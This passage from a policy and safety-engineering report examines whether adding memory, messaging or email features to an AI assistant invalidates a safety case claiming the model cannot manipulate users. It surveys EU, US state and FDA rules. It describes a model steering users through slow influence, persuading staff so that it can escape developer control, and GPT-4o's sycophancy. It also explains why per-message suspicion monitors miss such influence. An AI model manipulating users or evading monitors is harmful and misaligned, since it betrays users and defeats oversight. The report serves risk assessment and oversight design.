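The company may also need the results of a test it has not run to know whether memory "materially" undermines its justification. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring signatories to run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define and justify in advance. These trigger points can depend on affordances, so a provider could decide to run an evaluation whenever a product gained memory. But a provider could also base them only on time or on the computing power used in training. A light automated test might also miss slow influence.

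Signatories to the Code must send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. OpenAI's own framework omits propensities and affordances from the first exception, so OpenAI considers no update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A provider using that wording could treat a model with new memory as unchanged, whereas under the Code the new affordance would rule out the exception.

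The assistant's model does not qualify for the exception for similarly safe models just because it has the same weights as the chat window's model and scores the same on every benchmark. The provider must also know of no difference in affordances that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. An assistant that records a fear and waits two months to use it causes harm in a materially different way.

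After release, a signatory that runs its own products must monitor the model within them. It must also give independent evaluators free access to whichever version of the model on the market is most capable with regard to each risk, unless the model counts as similarly safe. For manipulation, this ought to mean the version with memory. But the Code allows providers to grant access through an API, and a bare API may not include the product's memory store or its messages to users. An evaluator with only bare API access could test the model thoroughly and still learn little about the assistant built on it.

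### When different companies make the model and the product

A company that makes both the model and the assistant knows when the assistant gains memory. But many products are built on another company's model. For example, a start-up might build a companion app through an API and add memory a year later.

The start-up does not take over the model provider's duties by doing this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For models with systemic risk, the equivalent figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Adding a memory store involves no training computation, however much it changes what the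 product can do.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, later development by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's duty to manage systemic risk therefore continues after release, whether it calls an updated model new or old. For the companion app, the duty stays with the company that made the model, which may not know that the start-up has added memory.

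Information flows mainly from the model provider to downstream companies. The provider must give them documentation on matters such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and what they need to integrate it. It could use this documentation to warn that its manipulation tests did not cover products with memory. Under the Code, the provider must also keep a description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only as far as it knows. Signatories recognise that they should cooperate with downstream companies. Neither the Code nor the documentation rules require downstream companies to tell the provider about new memory features, though the provider could write that duty into its API contract.

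The start-up does have duties for its own system. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people in particularly harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities, and it requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission presents both rules as protections against manipulation or deception. The ban applies to the companion app before and after it gains memory. It makes the start-up liable if the app manipulates people unlawfully, but it does not require a new test when the memory feature launches.

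The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, but the European Commission notes that the EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027. A general companion app may not count as high-risk anyway.

### Who enforces the European rules

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the European Commission's powers over the most advanced models. The Commission can request information, ask for access to a model to run its own tests, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, or request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice", so a provider that launched a memory feature without updating its report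 would probably receive questions before a fine.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because later development never creates a new model, a provider might argue that an older model keeps the 2027 deadline even after it gains memory.

Which authority supervises an AI product depends on who made the underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities generally supervise the rest.

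For ChatGPT or Gemini, one regulator can therefore look at both the model and the memory feature. For the start-up's companion app, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would normally supervise the app. The AI Office might have the model provider's manipulation tests and the national authority might know about the new memory feature, without either having both pieces of information.

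### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

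Adding memory does not obviously create a modified version of the model. The law's requirement refers throughout to the model, and people would not ordinarily say that a company had modified a model by storing notes next to it. A regulator could reply that the report has to describe uses and restrictions, and that both may change when a chatbot becomes a long-term companion. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer's published safety framework must include how the developer will revisit and update it, so a developer could settle the question by stating there which feature launches it treats as substantial modifications.

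Even if launching a memory feature counted as a reason to reassess, the developer would not necessarily have to reassess manipulation. BillTrack50 summarises the catastrophic risks under California's SB 53 as including the creation of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's governance framework, which it uses to comply with the law, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. It also defines loss of control to include any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

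Manipulation could lead to some of these outcomes. A model might persuade an employee to give it access that lets it escape its developer's control. A model that tricked people out of their money might also commit something like theft. But harm spread across many users would rarely meet the other conditions. In the earlier calculation, a million users made nearly 20,000 additional harmful investments. Each investment would have to lose about $50,000 for the total to reach $1 billion, and somebody would have to show that 20,000 separate decisions over 90 days were a single incident.

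*California SB 53* (2025) also applies only to frontier developers. In its findings, the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. A companion app built on a small model could be quite manipulative and still fall outside the current law.

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* likewise sets the starting point for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds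 and structure of both SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. A feature launch would therefore probably have much the same consequences in all three states.

Illinois goes further and requires large developers to have annual audits by independent third parties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer as much as $1 million the first time it breaks the law, and as much as $3 million each time after that. An auditor might notice that a developer had changed a product without revisiting its risk assessment. But the law concerns catastrophic risk, so the auditor would have little reason to ask about an assistant that gradually manipulates its users.

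### The rules compared

The table shows how each set of rules would apply if a product gained memory or outbound messaging while the weights stayed the same.

| Document | Trigger | Manipulation covered? | Feature-only change covered? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | A later version has new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Yes | Probably not, though the first assessment should include likely features | Google DeepMind |
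| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A significant change in deployment conditions makes earlier reports inapplicable | No | Yes, for other risks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined | Yes, mainly as influence campaigns | Yes, if the integration materially increases risk | OpenAI |
| EU Code, safety chapter | The justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined | Yes, if it targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Yes, if the change is material | The model provider, if it has signed |
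| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative systems | None; the ban applies at all times | Yes, in particularly harmful forms | The ban still applies, but requires no new assessment at launch | The system provider |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Only as a route to a catastrophe | Probably not | The frontier developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California and Illinois | Probably the same | Probably not | The frontier developer |
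| Illinois SB 315 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Only as a route to a catastrophe | Probably not | The frontier developer |

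## Deciding whether a feature change reopens the claim

Many of the rules that could require a new assessment apply only to "material" or "significant" changes, so somebody has to judge each change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. It recommends settling some of these judgments in advance by having an AI safety case list the events that require reassessment, such as a change in the scope of deployment, and the model versions, deployment contexts and capability thresholds for which the case holds. The company's rewritten claim already has limits of this kind, but the company still needs a procedure for when a product team proposes a change.

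### How safety engineers trace a change

A change can invalidate evidence without altering what engineers tested. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) point out that evidence can be invalidated by a new design, a new way of operating the system or a new environment, and that the effect may not be obvious.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a two-phase method for finding how a change affects a safety case. In the damage phase, engineers identify which part of the safety case the change challenges, then follow the links from that part to every claim that depends on it. In the recovery phase, they choose a repair and carry it out. The repair can cause damage elsewhere, so they may have to repeat the process.

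A change to a claim's context has the widest effect, because every claim beneath it inherits that context. In a safety case for the chat window, the context for the main claim would include "the product keeps no memory between conversations". Adding memory would therefore call into question everything below that claim, including test results that have not changed.

The method is deliberately pessimistic. It shows what a change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it actually affects. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons whenever the engineer decides that a change has no impact, because a wrong decision can hide the change's full consequences.

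A change can be difficult to notice. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption then fails even though no engineer has changed the train. Users who approve everything the assistant proposes without reading it would undermine a confirmation step in the same way.

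A safety case with a margin can survive some damage. In another of Kelly and McDermid's examples, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within five seconds. Analysis of the software gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the five-second claim, with time to spare, but the overall support is weaker until the engineers repeat the analysis.

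The company's claim has less protection because it relies mainly on one trial. That trial ruled out effects above about 1.6 percentage points, and the limit was 2, which leaves a margin of about 0.4 points. Three changes that each added 0.15 points would fit within the margin separately but exceed it together. The company therefore needs to keep a running total of the changes' effects as well as decide on each change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when unexpected risks appear.

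### A procedure for the assistant

The company could adapt this method as follows:

1. The product team records what the assistant can retain, whom it can reach and what it can do, both before and after the change.
2. The owner of the safety case, who should not belong to the product team, lists every condition, assumption and piece of evidence that the change might affect.
3. The owner checks whether the new configuration lies inside the configuration range, and whether the trial tested that part of the range.
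4. Testers estimate how much the change would help a determined attempt at manipulation, including in combination with existing features.
5. The company keeps, narrows, retests or withdraws the claim, and records why.

The claim may no longer hold after a feature change, even if the weights are the same. An owner who relies on the unchanged weights when listing assumptions is using what Lee and colleagues call reasoning by analogy, which they warn weakens as the context changes. In their example, a developer infers that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it has the same model architecture and safety features as a tool that hospitals have used for two years, and only the interface has changed. For manipulation, a new interface may be the change that matters most, because it can determine when and how often the model reaches a person.

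Reviewers can easily overlook how a new feature interacts with existing ones. If the assistant already has memory, accounts, outbound messaging and email access, a fifth feature can combine with one or more of them in 15 ways (2⁴ − 1). A reviewer could go through all 15 on paper in an afternoon and ask testers to try the most worrying ones on simulated users.

The table shows when each decision is appropriate, what evidence it needs and who should make it.

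| Decision | When it is appropriate | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The new configuration is inside the range, and the trial covered it | Trial records, checks that the product enforces its limits, and written reasons for finding no impact | The owner of the safety case |
| Narrow | The change takes only some users or uses outside the range | Proof that the product can keep the two groups apart, and a separate safety argument for the excluded group | The owner, with an independent reviewer's agreement |
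| Retest | The company wants the claim to cover a configuration that the trial did not | A new trial with the added feature at its limit | An independent reviewer, who approves the design beforehand and the result afterwards |
| Withdraw | A retest fails, or no useful narrower claim remains | A different safety argument, or proof that the feature is off | Whoever approved the original release |

Kelly and McDermid suggest repairing an argument by weakening its requirements, restricting its context or adding evidence. The company should be most careful about weakening a requirement. If a new feature pushed the effect to 2.5 points, raising the limit from 2 points to 3 would repair the argument but leave users worse off. Whoever approved the 2-point limit should have to approve any increase, and should be told why the company wants one.

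Narrowing the claim doesn't make anyone safer. People it no longer covers still use the product, so the company needs a separate argument for them.

### Three changes with the same weights

Suppose the company launched the assistant with settings well inside its limits, so that it deletes notes after 30 days, never messages users first and can only read email. The trial tested each feature at its limit, with notes kept for 90 days and one unprompted message a day. The product team now proposes unlimited memory, one unscheduled message a day and permission to send email without confirmation.

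Unlimited memory will eventually exceed the claim's 90-day limit. The oldest note is 30 days old on the day of the change, so no note will pass 90 days for another 60 days, which is too short for a new 90-day trial. The company can raise retention to 90 days now and keep the claim, because the trial covered that setting, but it should retest before raising it further.

No trial can test unlimited memory, so the company would have to choose a new limit, such as a year. A year-long trial with new volunteers would take as long as the claim lasts. Researchers could save time by recruiting long-standing users and, with their permission, creating notes from their saved conversations. These users have confided in the assistant, unlike volunteers with invented notes. But people who distrusted the assistant have probably stopped using it, so the trial might overstate the effect on newer users.

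One unscheduled message a day appears to be inside the range. However, the claim allows only one unprompted message of any kind, so the company could not later add a daily briefing as well. The owner also needs to check when the trial sent its messages. If every volunteer received the message at nine in the morning, the trial didn't test whether the model could exploit a moment when the user was easier to influence, such as just after a worrying email arrived. The company would then have to restrict the claim to fixed times or retest. If the model chose the time in the trial, the company can keep the claim, provided engineers confirm that the product blocks a second message.

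Permission to send email is outside the range, because the claim covers only an assistant that can read email but not send it. This would still be true if the user had to confirm each message. With this permission, the assistant could also write to a user's friends in the user's name and persuade them to invest. The trial did not measure this harm, and the claim counts only the users' own investments.

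A retest of the email permission would therefore need a new definition of harm and recipients who had agreed to take part. Researchers might recruit pairs of friends. In the meantime, the company could make the permission optional and narrow the claim to accounts without it. For accounts with the permission, the company would need an argument based on safeguards, such as a list of approved recipients and a delay during which the user can cancel a message. Without such an argument, it should not launch the permission.

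If the company wants all three changes, it also has to test them together, because separate trials of memory, messaging and email would miss behavior that combines them. For example, the assistant might recall a user saying a year ago that their brother was generous, email the brother about a joint investment, and message the user as soon as he replied.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to AI-based medical software before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its marketing submission for the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The August 2025 update keeps these three parts. Once the FDA has authorised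 the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan sets the pass criteria in advance, and the manufacturer must not make a change that fails if it can't resolve the failure. The impact assessment covers each change separately, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. Tests compare the modified device with both the original and the latest version, because comparing it only with the latest version could let small declines in performance add up unnoticed.

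The company could write a similar plan for memory. For example, it could commit to raising retention from 90 days to 180 if a 180-day trial rules out an effect above 2 points, and to keeping it at 90 otherwise. An independent reviewer would approve the plan before the trial, so the company could not change the threshold after seeing the result.

The comparison with medical software is limited because manipulation is harder to test. A manufacturer can test new software for reading scans on stored images that already have expert diagnoses. Each manipulation trial needs new volunteers and may last months, and even afterwards nobody can look up which decisions the model caused.

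FDA plans typically cover retraining a model on new data, accepting new inputs or improving performance for a particular group of patients. A change can be included only if the device keeps its intended use. A new feature in an assistant, by contrast, may change what people use it for without changing the model. Giving an assistant permission to send email might therefore fail that condition.

Every retest of the assistant also needs fresh elicitation, because the best strategy for manipulating people may change when a feature is added. The FDA may take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan, but if a developer wrote its own plan for manipulation testing, there might be no outside body to enforce it.

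### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT in April 2025 shows why a company should test changes in combination. The case involved a change in how the model behaved, not a failed claim about what it was incapable of doing. OpenAI had retrained the model, so its weights changed too.

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

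The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, and it had not asked its expert testers to look for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

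OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. This is weak evidence about memory because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the updated model with memory on and off.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt did not alter the model's weights, so OpenAI evidently expected a change in configuration to affect behaviour substantially.

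Monitoring worked quickly here because the problem was easy to see. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many could see excessive flattery in a single reply. If the model had instead steered people towards one investment over several months, each user would have seen only a few mild suggestions, and a weekend of monitoring would probably have found nothing.

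OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a measurement. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an extra trial phase with users who opt in. These measures would help the company in the example notice unwanted behaviour, but they would not support its inability claim.

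### Keeping the safety case up to date

Safety engineers have traditionally completed a safety case before a system enters service and expected few updates. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the reasoning in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*: if an argument needs updating after the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with. In a dynamic safety case, updates are normal. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* develops this idea with an example from aviation, and Cârlan and colleagues have extended it to frontier AI. Lee and colleagues describe that proposal as linking claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and using a partly automated system to revise the safety case.

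Some indicators would be easy to collect for the assistant, such as the age of the oldest note and the number of unprompted messages each user receives in a day. Others could be used to test the assumption that volunteers resemble ordinary users. If volunteers talked to the assistant once a day but a tenth of real users talk to it six times a day, the trial provides little evidence about that tenth.

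The company needs to choose a limit and a response for each indicator in advance. For example, it could state that it will reopen the claim if more than 5 per cent of users talk to the assistant over twice as often as the average volunteer did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one developer's monitoring plans lacked this kind of detail.

### What staged release can show

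In a staged release, a developer gives a feature to a small group before everyone else. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends tests on stored data first, followed by a limited or "shadow" deployment. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the old one and produces outputs but doesn't act on them. The assistant could draft its unscheduled messages without sending them, so reviewers could see what it would have said and when, but not how users would have responded.

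The company can measure how real users respond to a feature by releasing it to a limited number of them. In the trial, 2.6 per cent of people made the harmful investment when the model had no hidden goal. If the company gave the feature to 20,000 random users and compared them with 20,000 others, it would probably detect a rise of half a percentage point from that rate. But it can rarely see what people do with their savings, and it doesn't know what they would have chosen if fully informed. It might have to rely on surveys, which many users would ignore.

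Even a perfect measurement of manipulation during an ordinary release would not show that the model is unable to manipulate people, because it may not be trying to. A release with no sign of manipulation supports a trustworthiness argument rather than an inability argument. The release also exposes real users to the feature, so it should follow a retest, not replace one. A two-week release can't reveal an effect that takes three months to build up.

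### Why slow influence is hard to find

A model can steer someone over several weeks through messages that a reviewer would have no reason to object to if they read each one alone. It might mention rising prices one week and tell a story about someone who retired early two weeks later. Later it could ask whether the user's savings are keeping up, and eventually include a particular fund in a list of five.

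Suppose an automated monitor gives each message a suspicion score, and manipulative messages score 0.2 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones on average. If the company sets the alarm to flag 1 per cent of ordinary messages, the alarm will flag about 1.7 per cent of manipulative ones. If the monitor instead averages the scores of 90 messages from each user and flags 1 per cent of ordinary users, it will flag about a third of the users the model is manipulating. This assumes that scores vary independently from one message to the next, which is optimistic.

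Looking at whole histories reduces users' privacy. If the assistant has a million users and is manipulating 1,000 of them, the second monitor would flag about 330 of the 1,000, along with nearly 10,000 users who aren't being manipulated. To tell the two groups apart, somebody might have to read three months of each flagged user's private conversations. To find influence that takes six months, the company would also have to keep conversations for six months, even though the assistant deletes its own notes after 90 days.

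A monitor could look for changes in the user instead of suspicious messages. Mitchell and colleagues say that a trend over many sessions gives a fuller picture of the risk than a single mention of depressive thoughts. But they warn that models that infer psychological traits from text can be biased and, without proper validation, provide only weak approximations. A company that scored every user for loneliness or dependence would hold very sensitive data, some of it wrong, and a manipulative model with access to the scores could use them to choose its targets.

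The company can reduce the intrusion by scoring the text, deleting it, and comparing group averages, so that nobody reads individual histories. This works best when the model influences many users in the same way. If it targets one user in a thousand, the effect almost disappears in the average. The company could also monitor volunteers more closely, but they may not be typical users.

### Would reassessing every feature halt product work?

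Product teams may change an assistant every week, but maintaining a safety case is slow. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research, found that companies still do it by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors, and that existing methods flag more parts of a safety case than a change affects. Retesting the assistant in a trial as large as the original could cost about £900,000 in payments to volunteers. A company that ran such trials one after another could test only about four features a year.

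Most changes would not need a trial. Suppose the product team makes 200 changes a year. Perhaps 160 of them, such as new colours or faster loading, don't affect what the assistant can retain, whom it can reach or what it can do, and the owner can dismiss them in minutes. Another 30 might fall inside the range and need only a check of the trial records. If the company dropped or restricted four of the remaining ten, it could test the other six together in one trial.

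If the company tests all six features together and the model succeeds in manipulating people, it won't know which feature was responsible and may have to delay them all. The company could also avoid some retests by planning ahead. If the product team expects to want 180 days of memory next year, the original trial could include it.

A procedure that requires too much paperwork could also make people careless. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what a company already wanted to do. An owner who has to write five pages about a new colour scheme may give no more thought to a new memory setting than to the colours. The first check should therefore be short and focus on the assistant's abilities rather than the size of the change, since engineers might extend memory from 90 days to forever by editing one line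 of code.

Some companies won't be able to afford even one long trial. A start-up could still follow the procedure's inexpensive early steps and leave out features it can't test. If it wants those features anyway, it should drop the inability claim and explain which safeguards it relies on instead.
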